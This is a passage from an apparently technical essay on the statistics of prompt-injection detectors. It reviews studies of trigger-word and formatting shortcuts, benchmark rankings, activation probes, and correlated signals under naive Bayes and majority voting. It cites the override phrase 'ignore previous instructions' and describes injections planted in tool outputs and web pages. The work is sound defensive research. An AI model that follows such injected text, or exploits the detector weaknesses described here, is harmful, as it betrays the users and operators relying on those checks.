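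Existing detectors seem to fall short of the ideal even on a fixed test set. A detector that used the true likelihood ratio would catch at least as many attacks as any other at every false-positive rate, so if one detector catches more than another at one rate but fewer at a different rate, neither uses the true ratio. Akinrele and Gowda gave the same text to a classifier based on word frequencies and to DeBERTa, a pre-trained language model that they trained further on labelled prompts. On a test set whose benign prompts contain words typical of attacks, DeBERTa detected 35% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate and the word-frequency classifier detected 23%. At a 10% rate, DeBERTa detected 64% and the word-frequency classifier 75%. Chance might explain the reversal, because DeBERTa's result at the 10% rate had a standard deviation of 38 percentage points across three training runs.

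### Whether the data are sufficient

With k yes-or-no features there are 2^k possible combinations. Two cues give the four rows of the table, ten features give 1,024 rows, and 42 give more than four trillion. Nobody can count benign and injected outputs in every row, so a classifier has to assume some simpler form for the ratio. Logistic regression, for example, assumes that its logarithm is a weighted sum:

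log L(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

This leaves only k + 1 numbers to estimate.

Even one row's ratio can be hard to estimate precisely. If the 5 benign outputs with both cues came from a real sample of 1,000, the true rate could plausibly be from 1.6 to 11.7 per 1,000. The ratio of 176 could then be as low as 75 or as high as 540. A detector with a very low false-positive rate depends on rare benign inputs like these.

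The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that a linear model with equal weights often predicts about as well as one with weights fitted to data. The developer chooses the features, decides whether each one raises or lowers the score, and adds them up. This approach falls between a single rule and full learning, because it uses every feature but learns no weights.

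A short calculation shows why equal weights can do so well. Suppose three uncorrelated features, all on the same scale, deserve weights of 3, 2 and 1. The correlation between the equal-weight score and the ideal score is:

(3 + 2 + 1) / √(3 × (3² + 2² + 1²)) ≈ 0.93

If each pair of features has a correlation of 0.5, the figure rises to 0.98. Fitting the weights can then improve the score only slightly, and it introduces errors in the weights. According to *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (2026), equal weights can outperform fitted ones when the sample is so small that these errors exceed the real differences between the features.

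This is the trade-off between bias and variance again, and statisticians disagreed in the 1970s about how often it favors equal weights. *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature* (2019) recounts that Wainer claimed equal weights help in almost any circumstance, while Pruzek and Frederick thought they help only in very limited situations.

The two-cue table supports Dawes as much as it supports joint learning, since one point per cue gives the best test at a 0.5% false-positive rate. But both of those cues are good, and the features developers use vary much more in quality. *Detection Method for Prompt Injection by Integrating Pre-trained Model and Heuristic Feature* (Ji, Li and Mao, 2025) defines ten yes-or-no features, eight of them based on word lists. The lists include "time" as a sign of urgency, "great" as a sign of flattery, "personal" as a sign of secrecy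 and "manager" as a sign of impersonation. A harmless email saying that a manager sent great notes in time for a personal review would set off at least four of the ten features. Unlike an equal-weight count, a classifier can learn to give such words little weight.

Rao, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline*, tried a count of this kind and dropped it. They report that the count flagged benign prompts containing common keywords and missed newer, paraphrased attacks, but they give no figures for these errors. They replaced it with a linear classifier that learned weights for words and phrases from more than 28,000 prompts. The classifier was 93.4% accurate and caught 96.5% of the attacks, but it also blocked 13% of the benign prompts, which is far too many for an agent that reads thousands of harmless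 outputs. The comparison doesn't settle the argument with Dawes, because the two detectors used different features. A fairer test would fit weights to the same cues that went into the count.

More data of the same kind may not help much if the attacks change. Hashmi and colleagues trained a model to predict which attack emails would get an assistant to call a tool, using entries from LLMail-Inject, a public attack contest with two phases. F1 was 0.527 when they split the entries at random for training and testing, but 0.077 when they trained on the 370,724 entries from the first phase and tested on the second. Choosing the best threshold in hindsight raised the second score only to 0.137. Successful tool calls were rarer in the second phase, which lowers F1, but by much less than the drop seen here. Predicting which attacks work is a different task from telling attacks from benign emails,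 but the result suggests that a random split can make a dataset look sufficient when it isn't.

The benign examples also matter, because they determine the denominator of the likelihood ratio. Hashmi and colleagues trained a text classifier on two attack collections, and it flagged 65.2% of the harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts in NotInject. After they added some NotInject prompts to the training data, it flagged 0.6% of the rest.

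A developer with few labelled examples can also use a model that has learned from other text. Hashmi and colleagues gave gpt-4.1-mini, a general-purpose language model, written instructions but no training examples. It caught 75% of the NVIDIA attacks, compared with 2.3% for their own detector, at a similar false-positive rate on NotInject. It also had a higher mean F1, although it did worse on BIPIA. Like AgentWatcher's monitor, such a model considers many properties of a text together, but it has not been fitted to these attacks. The fourth premise is therefore too strong as a general claim. Labelled data can be enough for inputs that resemble the training set, but much of what a detector needs for other inputs may have to come from other sources.

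### What extra features have added in practice

Hand-written features can improve a detector that already uses a language model. Ji and colleagues' detector, DMPI-PMHFE, runs each prompt through DeBERTa to get a list of numbers representing its meaning, appends the ten yes-or-no features, and passes everything to a small neural network. On an outside set of 354 prompts, F1 was 84.2% with DeBERTa alone, 86.5% with the word-list features added, and 90.2% with all ten. The full detector classified about 14 more prompts correctly than DeBERTa alone and raised almost two thirds fewer false alarms.

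On 1,300 prompts similar to the training data, the extra features raised detection from 93.3% to 98.6%, but precision fell from 99.6% to 98.0%, which implies about five times as many false alarms. The study covers only direct injections and does not report how much the results vary between training runs. GPT-4o wrote 3,000 of the study's prompts to represent known attack patterns, which probably favors features designed around such patterns.

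In a more demanding test, Akinrele and Gowda fine-tuned RoBERTa, another pre-trained language model, on labelled prompts. They then used logistic regression to combine its score with their structural signals, such as attempts to override instructions or imitate a system message. The table shows detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate, averaged over three training splits.

| Test set | RoBERTa alone | With structural signals |
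|---|---|---|
| Prompts like the training data | 55.1% | 56.3% |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | 43.6% | 45.6% |
| Injections and benign prompts with attack-like words | 11.1% | 27.9% |
| A standard injection benchmark | 10.0% | 11.8% |

Three of the four gains are no more than two points. The fourth is large but uncertain, because RoBERTa alone had a standard deviation of 11 points on that set and adding the signals lowered the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.76. Combining the same signals into a single total removed the gain, leaving detection at 10.1%.

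Extra features also made detection much worse in one case. When Akinrele and Gowda added a few flags for typical attack phrases to their word-frequency classifier, detection on the set with attack-like benign prompts fell from 23% to 1%. Adding features could not reduce detection if the classifier used the true likelihood ratio, but this one had learned its weights from 694 prompts, only 190 of them benign. It may have relied on the flags as surface cues that happened to separate the classes in training.

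Prompt-shield shows what can go wrong when a detector combines signals by a fixed rule instead of a learned one. It takes the highest confidence among its component detectors and adds a bonus, so another component can raise the risk score but never lower it. Munirathinam says this rule also double-counts correlated signals. The synonym detector described earlier raised F1 from 0.033 to 0.378 on the deepset collection, but with a false-positive rate of 3.8% on NotInject. On AgentDojo it caught one more attack out of 35 and flagged three more benign tasks out of 97, so F1 hardly changed.

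In the two-cue example, the equivalent rule would block any output with either cue, which catches 98% of injections but flags 20.5% of benign outputs. A joint classifier could instead learn to act on a synonym match only when other evidence supports it.

*A Fraud-Detection-Inspired Framework for LLM Agents Security* (Yu, Guo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the widest range of features. Its classifier takes 42 features from a whole interaction, covering the current prompt, the session so far, the proposed tool, the surrounding context and how the agent's actions develop over several turns. It combines 180 small decision trees, each testing up to four features in sequence. The classifier caught 66% of the attacks with a precision of 90%, giving an F1 of 0.76. A rule that counts suspicious keywords raised practically no false alarms but caught only 25% of the attacks, giving an F1 of 0.40.

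That precision would be much lower in ordinary use, because half of the test interactions were attacks. If half of the individual points at which Yu and colleagues scored the classifier were also attacks, its false-positive rate was about 7%. At that rate, with one attack per 1,000 inputs, fewer than one alarm in 100 would signal a real attack.

Much of the advantage also seems to come from reading more than one turn. A text classifier that read only the current turn scored an F1 of 0.26, and one that read the last three turns scored 0.71. The features may be worth using for their speed alone, since the 42-feature classifier took 4.6 milliseconds per check and the text classifiers took about 43 milliseconds.

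Yu and colleagues then trained the classifier on one group of features at a time. With only the 11 features that track actions across turns, it had an F1 of 0.76, compared with 0.81 with all 42. Leaving out the six context features raised the score to 0.82. The same 42-feature design had scored 0.76 in the main comparison, so differences of a few hundredths probably mean little.

A larger concern is that Yu and colleagues generated all 12,000 interactions from templates. They labelled an interaction as adversarial if it led to both a sensitive file read and an external data transfer, or to an unauthorized privileged action. One of the 11 features counts the turns between a sensitive read and a later external message, which is very close to the definition of the label.

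## Whether a trained classifier really uses several features

A classifier that receives 42 features may still rely mostly on one of them, because training rewards correct labels regardless of how the classifier reaches them. If one feature is enough to sort nearly all the training examples, training does little to make the classifier use the others, and the advantages of joint learning may never appear.

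### How training rewards a shortcut

A *shortcut* is a surface cue that separates the classes in the training data but isn't what makes an input an attack. Suppose a training set has 500 attacks and 500 benign texts, and the word "ignore" appears in 480 of the attacks and 5 of the benign texts. A classifier that looks only for "ignore" gets 97.5% of the examples right, so also weighing the source, the user's request and the requested action could correct at most 25 of its 1,000 answers. In use, it would flag a programmer who asks whether to ignore a warning, and miss any attack that avoids the word. It would make the same errors as a rule that matches "ignore", and the developer could not see that it relies on that word.

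Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, express the condition for this using mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. Let z be the label and φ(x) a surface feature of the input x. Training can succeed by relying on the surface feature when:

I(φ(x); z) ≫ I(intent(x); z)

In the invented example, the label carries one bit of uncertainty, and the word "ignore" removes 0.84 bits of it. If the labels are correct, intent determines the label and removes the whole bit, so the inequality cannot hold literally. It makes more sense if the right-hand side includes only the information about intent that the model can extract from the text it receives. A detector that receives a tool output without the user's request may be able to extract very little.

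### Position and topic in fine-tuned models

Li and colleagues looked for shortcuts in two kinds of defense using three sets of harmless inputs. The sets vary the position of a question in the prompt, the presence of trigger words common in attacks, and the topic. StruQ and SecAlign fine-tune the agent's own model to follow instructions in one part of the prompt and ignore any in the part reserved for data. The other defenses are stand-alone detectors. They tested the detectors only on trigger words, so the results on position and topic apply only to the fine-tuned models.

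For the position test, the team put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt. The table shows how often each model failed to answer questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

| Model | Defense | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral | None | 2.7% | 2.3% |
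| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

Li and colleagues call these failures refusals, but they counted any response without an identifiable answer, including one that skipped the question. The 90% figure is also hard to interpret because the Llama prompt put the second question in a separate slot labelled "input", which resembles the slot these defenses reserve for data. A model that ignored a question there may have been behaving as intended. The Mistral prompt put both questions in the same block of instructions, so its 89.6% is better evidence of a shortcut. When prompts contained five questions, Mistral with StruQ answered far less often from the second question on, while the undefended model's response rate held steady.

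The topic test is less convincing. Li and colleagues measured accuracy on MMLU and two sets of science and mathematics problems, which are unlike the text in the defenses' training data. Average accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower with a defense than without. But for three of the four defended models, this average equals the accuracy over both positions in the two-question test, so much of the drop probably comes from the question's position. On first questions alone, the averages fell by 3 to 7 points. The test also includes no familiar topics for comparison.

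Trigger words had a smaller effect on the fine-tuned models. The team asked each model whether harmless prompts containing three trigger words were injections. Across models and defenses, fine-tuning changed the share flagged by −3 to +12 percentage points, and no defended model flagged more than 16%.

### Trigger words in stand-alone detectors

In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built the NotInject prompts to test whether detectors rely on trigger words. (InjecGuard was later renamed PIGuard, and this is not the Liu who compared fifteen detectors.) They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of benign prompts, then picked those that ranked much higher among the attacks. A language model and three human reviewers removed words with no real connection to attacks. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless prompts, a third with one trigger word, a third with two and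 a third with three.

The first version of Meta's Prompt Guard let through fewer than 1% of the harmless prompts in NotInject, although it caught 97% of attacks in other test sets. ProtectAI v2 let through 57% of the NotInject prompts. Because every prompt in NotInject is harmless, a detector that never raised an alarm would score 100%, so 50% is not a meaningful baseline, although Li and Liu describe ProtectAI v2's score as close to random guessing. Llama Guard 3, a general safety classifier, let through 99.7% of the NotInject prompts but caught only 28% of the attacks in the other test sets.

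Li and Liu also tested for this shortcut by giving their own detector every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so if the detector flags one, it has learned to treat that token as suspicious whatever the context. After they retrained the detector with harmless sentences containing such tokens, the share of NotInject prompts it classified as harmless rose from 64% to 87%.

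Li and colleagues later tested five detectors on the NotInject prompts that contain three trigger words, then deleted the trigger words and tested again. The table shows the share of these harmless prompts that each detector flagged.

| Detector | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with three trigger words | Same prompts, trigger words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
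| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The abstract says that a single trigger token raises false refusals by up to 50%. That figure seems to come from Lakera Guard's 49-point rise between the first two columns, but those columns use different prompts, and each prompt in the second set has three trigger words. The last two columns are a fairer comparison because only the trigger words differ. In that comparison, the three words add 30 points for ProtectAI v2 and 11 for Lakera Guard. Most of Lakera Guard's false alarms must therefore come from something else in these prompts, perhaps their subject matter or GPT-4o-mini's style. Deleting words can also garble a sentence, which might affect the score.

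Trigger words caused significant problems for ProtectAI v2, but the effect varies widely between detectors. Deleting them hardly changed the deepset detector's results because it flagged nearly everything anyway.

In a related test, Shire and Kim (2026, *PIDS-Bench*) collected 872 harmless prompts that people had written for other purposes and that mention security, instructions or the behavior of AI models. Their DeBERTa model, fine-tuned to detect injections, reached an F1 of 0.988 on text like its training data, but at a threshold of 0.5 it flagged 31% of the 872 prompts. No threshold fixed this without missing many attacks. In one training run on a larger set that also included 600 specially written prompts, 32% of the harmless prompts scored at least 0.9 and 63% scored at most 0.1, with few in between.

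Shire and Kim also ran a list of keyword rules, which flagged 23% of the larger set, compared with 38% for DeBERTa. The trained classifier therefore raised more false alarms on these prompts, but the rules caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the ordinary test. DeBERTa had clearly learned far more than a short list of phrases, but it still flagged many prompts that discussed attacks without attempting one.

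### The form of the input

PIGuard does well on NotInject, but it flags "Password updated." and 29.5% of the benign outputs in a clean run of AgentDojo. Liu found that formatting accounts for many of these false alarms. On a test set that also contained attacks, removing the field names and leaving only the values cut PIGuard's false-positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7% and barely changed detection at the default threshold. A detector that relies less on trigger words can evidently still rely on other surface cues.

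To measure such effects, Liu needed tool outputs with reliable labels. AgentDojo includes the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran these calls without a language model and without any attack, so every output was benign. Liu then planted attacks wherever the benchmark lets an attacker write, repeated the calls, and labelled an output as injected if it differed from its clean counterpart. An earlier attempt had searched for the attack text, but AgentDojo changes the line breaks in longer text, so the search missed one common attack and labelled every output containing it as benign.

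Liu added a second agent benchmark, τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. It contains no attacks, so Liu took some from another collection, InjecAgent, and appended them to product names, which a marketplace seller could write. The third test, BIPIA, has attacks inserted into emails, tables and answers to programming questions. The table shows detection rates for five of the fifteen detectors at a 1% false-positive rate.

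| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |

PIGuard ranked first of fifteen detectors on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. Liu compared the full rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of detector pairs in the same order on two benchmarks minus the share in opposite orders, and runs from −1 to 1. Between BIPIA and AgentDojo, τ was 0.01, with 53 of the 105 pairs in the same order and 52 in opposite orders. The better of two detectors on BIPIA was therefore also the better one on AgentDojo about as often as chance would predict. Between the two agent benchmarks, τ was 0.28, which could be chance with so few detectors.

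False-positive rates were more consistent, with a Kendall's τ of 0.67 between their rankings on AgentDojo and τ-bench. But a low rate on ordinary text did not imply a low rate on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged only about 1% of emails and an even smaller share of web pages, but two thirds of the benign τ-bench outputs.

Liu argues that a detector works on inputs whose form resembles its training inputs. PIGuard's published training data includes 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, with the surrounding email, table or code, and 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks, but only as short prompts and never inside a tool output. Liu had planted all 62 attacks in the same kind of output on τ-bench, which allowed a controlled comparison. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing attacks from its training data and 55.8% of those containing the other nine.

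If PIGuard had learned to recognize the attacks themselves, it should have done better on the familiar ones. The comparison has only nine unfamiliar attacks, so it could have missed a moderate benefit from familiarity, but any benefit was evidently too small to make up for the unfamiliar setting. Horizon-Labs, by contrast, led on both agent benchmarks even though Liu found none of the three benchmarks' attacks in its training sources. Those sources do contain other injections planted in documents and tool responses.

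Liu could check the training data of only these two detectors, and the explanation does not fit every case. The description published with Prompt Guard 2 mentions no training on agent inputs, yet the detector caught more than half of the injections on both agent benchmarks. Liu thinks Prismor scored high on AgentDojo simply because the benchmark's attacks are explicit commands to the model, much like the direct injections in Prismor's training data.

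Computer-use agents have a similar problem. The benchmark *BrowseSafe++* (2026) presents the same web pages in several formats, each containing the full injection. Detection fell by 14 to 16 points when the pages were in Markdown, a plain-text format, and the ranking of the models changed.

### Adding the user's request

One possible remedy is to give the detector the feature that seemed most useful earlier, a comparison with the user's request. Sheltron, a small detector with 68 million parameters, can take the request as an extra input. When Liu supplied it, the AUROC on AgentDojo rose from 0.86 to 0.91, but detection at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 20.1% to 9.0%. False alarms at the default threshold also increased, from 10.6% to 26.0% of benign outputs on AgentDojo and from 4.4% to 69.7% on τ-bench.

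A detector that had learned to use the request would do at least as well with it as without it. Sheltron's documentation does not describe giving the detector the request, and the detector may never have learned to use it. Adding an input to an existing classifier does not ensure that the classifier will compare it with the other inputs.

Liu also gave the request to two general-purpose models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and asked whether the tool output was trying to make the assistant do something else. The models caught between 54% and 78% of the injections on the agent benchmarks at the same false-positive rate, better than most of the small detectors but worse than Horizon-Labs. Liu did not run these models without the request, so it is unclear how much of their success came from comparing the tool output with the request and how much from their size.

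Sheltron, which accepts a label for the source of a text, also shows how strongly one feature can move a score. Changing that label from "other" to "tool result" cut false alarms on τ-bench from 85.6% to 4.4%. But detection at a 1% false-positive rate rose only from 92.3% to 95.2%, and on AgentDojo it fell from 30.3% to 20.1%. The label mostly shifted the scores of attacks and benign outputs together, which greatly changes results at a fixed threshold but does little to tell the two apart.

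### What internal signals measure

Some detectors use a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, instead of the text alone. *False Sense of Security* (2026) reports that such detectors of malicious input mostly learned instruction patterns and trigger words rather than meaning, and that simple methods based on short word sequences did about as well.

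Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, asked whether these detectors respond to the presence of an injection or to its influence on the model. They compared five methods on two open models, using 2,000 attacks per model and the same 1,000 benign inputs, and divided the attacks by whether the model had followed them. The table shows each method's AUROC for separating each group of attacks from the benign inputs.

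| Method | What it measures | Qwen: failed attacks | Qwen: successful attacks | Gemma: failed attacks | Gemma: successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | Whether the input contains an injection | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| J-Lens | Attack-related concepts in the activations | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Attention Tracker | Attention moving away from the user's task | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
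| Role Confusion | Whether outside text resembles a system instruction | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Exposure probe | Whether the agent has just met an injection | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

PIShield and J-Lens were better at finding failed attacks, while the other three were better at finding successful ones. Gupta and Tembey suggest that blatant injections are easy for the model to both recognize and reject. If so, a detector that measures whether the model recognizes an injection would score the least harmful attacks highest. An overall detection rate hides this because it counts an attack the model would have ignored the same as one it would have followed.

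The exposure probe fits this account less well, because its training labels also marked whether an injection was present, not whether the model obeyed it. Recognizing an injection does not guarantee that a model will resist it, either. In *BrowseSafe++*, when a model followed an injection on a web page, the same model flagged that page as an attack in a separate test 74% of the time.

The study covers only two models, and Gupta and Tembey adapted several of the methods to fit a common prompt format. To strengthen the test, they also rewrote some failed attacks using a fixed recipe and kept the versions that worked. These rewrites make up 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma, so their shared wording could explain part of the difference there. They make up only 7% on Qwen, where the same pattern appears.

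### Finding out how many features a classifier uses

A developer can start with pairs of inputs that differ in one feature. For example, one version of an email might contain "override" and the other a neutral technical word of similar length. The developer does this for each feature, in both benign texts and attacks, and records how much the score changes. Comparing log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), is better than comparing raw risk scores, because a score near 1 can hardly rise. This step needs no access to the training data, so it also works on a purchased detector.

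The changes can be turned into a rough count. If dⱼ is the average size of the change when feature j changes, the effective number of features is:

(d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ)² / (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₖ²)

Four features that each move the log-odds by the same amount give a count of 4. If one feature moves the log-odds by 6 and the other three by 0.5 each, the count is about 1.5, and the classifier is close to being a single rule. The result depends on how much the developer changes each feature, so the changes should be of a size that occurs in practice.

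Pairs should also cover different contexts, because a feature may matter more when another is present. In the two-cue example from the previous section, adding a request the user did not make should multiply the odds of an attack by 352 if the text already contains an instruction to the assistant, but only by 20 if it doesn't. If a classifier relies on the instruction alone, its output will not change in either case.

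The pairs have to be closely matched to be informative. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) trained a simple classifier on a model's activations to distinguish screenshots with malicious banners from clean ones, and it reached an AUROC of 0.998. When they replaced the malicious text with gibberish of the same length, in the same font and position, the AUROC between the malicious and gibberish banners was 0.489, no better than chance. It was 0.718 against harmless instructions and 0.990 against colored rectangles without text. The classifier had mainly learned to detect banners with writing on them, though the result for harmless instructions is consistent with some sensitivity to meaning. These figures are imprecise because each comparison had only 20 test cases.

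The next step is ablation, which means removing a feature or a group of features, retraining the classifier and measuring the loss. A large loss shows that the removed features held information the others lack. A small loss is harder to interpret, as Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, discovered. Fomin trained classifiers on activations from 18 datasets of attacks and benign prompts, leaving out one dataset at a time. If wⱼ is the weight of feature j with all the data, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight without dataset i, the feature's retention is:

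rⱼ = minimum over i of wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ

A retention near 1 means the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out. Fomin counted features below 0.5 as shortcuts, and found 14 among the 50 most heavily weighted features on one model and 22 among the top 50 on another. Depending on the cutoff, the first count ranges from 7 to 28. Removing the 14 shortcuts lowered the AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features carried much of the same information. A developer who ablated them and saw almost no loss might wrongly conclude that the classifier had never relied on them.

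The reverse test, which trains a classifier on the suspected shortcut alone, avoids some of this difficulty. Li, Fan and Zhuang tried this for injections in page text and tool results, using four numbers that describe only the length of the prompt and the position in the task. These numbers gave an AUROC of 1.000, while the classifier that used activations reached 0.705 and 0.771. One of the four numbers was the change in length from the clean version of the same input, which is always zero for a clean input and which no real agent would have. The test set therefore contained a shortcut good enough for a perfect score, so even a perfect score on it would not show that a detector uses the content of the input. The result also doesn't show that the activation classifier used length.

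The last step is to hold out whole families of attacks, not just individual ones. PIGuard's training data includes attacks from only one half of BIPIA, but it detected 97.9% of attacks across both halves and 95.1% in the unseen half alone. Both halves come from the same generator and sit in the same kinds of documents, so the unseen half was hardly new.

When Fomin held out entire datasets, including the benign ones, the AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.912. On three other models it fell by 8 to 17 percentage points. On one dataset, accuracy was 94.5% when other examples from it were in the training data and 69.1% when none were. A classifier could also tell which dataset a prompt came from 97% of the time. Most of the datasets contain only attacks or only benign prompts, so the source usually determines the label. Fomin does not attribute the whole drop to this shortcut, since a new dataset may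 also contain attacks that are harder to detect.

A classifier that uses only one feature may also do well on held-out families if that feature occurs in all of them. Many published attack collections contain some version of "ignore previous instructions", so a classifier that detects only this phrase would lose little accuracy when any one collection is left out of training. Paired examples would reveal this reliance, because the classifier's score would drop sharply when the phrase was reworded.

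## Correlated signals and the double counting of evidence

A classifier that uses several features can still err by treating them as independent evidence when they are not. If five detectors react to the phrase "ignore previous instructions", their five alarms provide no more evidence than one. How much a second alarm adds depends on how the detectors behave among attacks and, separately, among benign inputs.

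### Conditional independence

Two signals A and B are *conditionally independent* given the class C if, once the class is known, either signal is no help in predicting the other:

P(A, B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)

Salinas and Stanford (2024) emphasize in *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* that conditional independence differs from ordinary independence, P(A, B) = P(A) × P(B). Two good detectors cannot be independent in the ordinary sense, because both react to attacks. Suppose each flags 80% of attacks and 10% of benign inputs, and half of the test inputs are attacks. If the detectors are conditionally independent, they give the same verdict on 75% of the inputs. Two detectors that each flagged 45% of the inputs at random, the same overall rate, would agree on only 50.5%. The extra agreement arises because both detectors are usually right,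 not because one repeats the other.

Overall agreement is therefore a poor measure of dependence. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) instead count how often two models choose the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. This measure is useless for detectors with only two verdicts, because two detectors that are both wrong about an input always agree.

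A developer can instead check, using only attacks, whether the second detector does better on those the first one caught. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes this pattern in medical tests. For example, if the second detector catches 80% of attacks overall, it might catch 92% of those the first detector flagged and only 32% of those the first detector missed. The developer should repeat the check on benign inputs, because signals can be independent in one class but not in the other.

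### How naive Bayes counts one cue five times

If signals are conditionally independent, a developer can combine them without ever having observed them together. The likelihood ratio for the whole set is the product of the separate ratios, so their logarithms add up:

log(odds of attack) = log(prior odds) + log L₁ + log L₂ + … + log Lₖ

A *naive Bayes* classifier uses this formula whether or not the signals are independent. It needs only each signal's rates among attacks and among benign inputs, not counts for trillions of combinations.

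Suppose the prior odds of an attack are 1 to 1,000, and a cue with a likelihood ratio of 4 is present. The odds rise to 4 in 1,000, a risk of about 0.4%. Now suppose five detectors all respond only to this cue. Naive Bayes multiplies the odds by 4 five times, or by 1,024, and returns a risk of about 51%.

Two copies are enough to raise the risk to 1.6%, so an agent with a 1% threshold would wrongly block the input. Four copies raise it to 20.4%, so even the summarizing agent, with its 20% threshold, would block it.

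Double counting can also hide attacks. If the cue occurs in 80% of attacks and 20% of benign inputs, its absence has a likelihood ratio of 1/4. If an input lacks the cue but shows another, independent signal with a ratio of 50, its true risk is about 1.2%. Naive Bayes counts the missing cue five times and estimates the risk at 0.005%.

*Snorkel* (2017) describes a system that labels training data by combining the votes of hand-written heuristics, which can also lead to double counting. In its simplest form, the system treats the votes as independent. It can also model chosen pairs of heuristics as correlated, so that two similar heuristics do not count as two full votes.

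### Why naive Bayes often works anyway

Naive Bayes often classifies well even though its assumption of independence is nearly always false. Domingos and Pazzani (1997), in *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*, compared it with three other learning programs on 28 datasets. One of these was C4.5, a successor to the decision-tree program in Holte's study. Naive Bayes was more accurate than C4.5 on 19 of the datasets, and its average accuracy was 79.1%, against 77.2% for C4.5. Many of the datasets had strongly dependent features, but the amount of dependence explained at most 4% of the variation in naive Bayes's accuracy relative to the other programs.

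Their explanation is that picking the more likely class is easier than estimating its probability. If the true probability is 51% and naive Bayes returns 99%, it still picks the right class even though its estimate is badly wrong.

They also worked through a case with two equally common classes and three features, where B is an exact copy of A, and C is independent of both. Let p be the probability of the first class given A alone, and q its probability given C alone. The best rule chooses the first class when q > 1 − p. Naive Bayes counts A twice, so it chooses the first class when:

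q > (1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

The two rules disagree only when C points the other way and is stronger than A but weaker than A counted twice. If all values of p and q are equally likely, this happens in about 10% of cases.

This argument supports a detector's ranking of inputs more than its risk scores. Counting a cue five times exaggerates its effect but does not reverse it, so an input with the cue still ranks above an otherwise identical input without it. If naive Bayes counts every cue the same number of times, the whole ranking is correct. A developer who sets the threshold by measuring false alarms on benign inputs needs only the ranking.

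The probabilities themselves are wrong, and the argument does not cover a threshold of 1%. Domingos and Pazzani assume in their proofs that both kinds of mistake are equally bad, which means a threshold of 50%, and they leave the unequal case to future work. Naive Bayes can also rank inputs wrongly if it counts one cue more than once but not another. In the example above, it ranks the input with the strong independent signal far below one with only the repeated cue, although the input with the independent signal is about three times as likely to be an attack.

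*Weak Supervision for Improved Precision in Search Systems* (2025) claims that minor violations of independence do little harm to a search engine's ranking. This is plausible because the combined labels are used only to train a second model, which treats them as noisy. A detector that blocks inputs based on its risk score has no such second model.

### Majority votes and the Condorcet jury theorem

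Developers can also combine detectors by voting. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark of injection detectors for web agents, tries two versions, one that flags an input if any detector does and one that requires a majority. Suppose three detectors are each right 80% of the time. A majority is right when at least two of them are, so if their errors are independent, its accuracy is:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

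If the three detectors are identical, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as any one of them.

The general result is the *Condorcet jury theorem*, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that voters are right or wrong independently, each with the same probability of being right, which is above one half. The probability that the majority is right then increases with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1.

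The independence premise usually fails. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021) point out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* that voters who never communicate can still make the same errors because they have seen the same evidence or learned the same methods. Dietrich and List (2004) argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that this is the normal situation in court. Similarly, detectors that read the same tool output can all miss an attack if its text looks harmless.

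Another version of the theorem requires independence only within each class, but each voter must then be right more than half the time in each class. Dietrich and Spiekermann note that independence becomes more plausible as the cases are divided more finely, but most voters will be wrong in some of the resulting groups. Subtle indirect injections are an example, since prompt-shield's patterns caught only about 37% of them. If three detectors each had that detection rate and made independent errors, a majority vote would catch 31% of these injections, and adding more detectors would lower the rate further.

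Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, calculate how much correlation costs when voters are better than chance. In their model, each voter's score is partly a factor common to all voters and partly individual noise. As the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate in a given class approaches:

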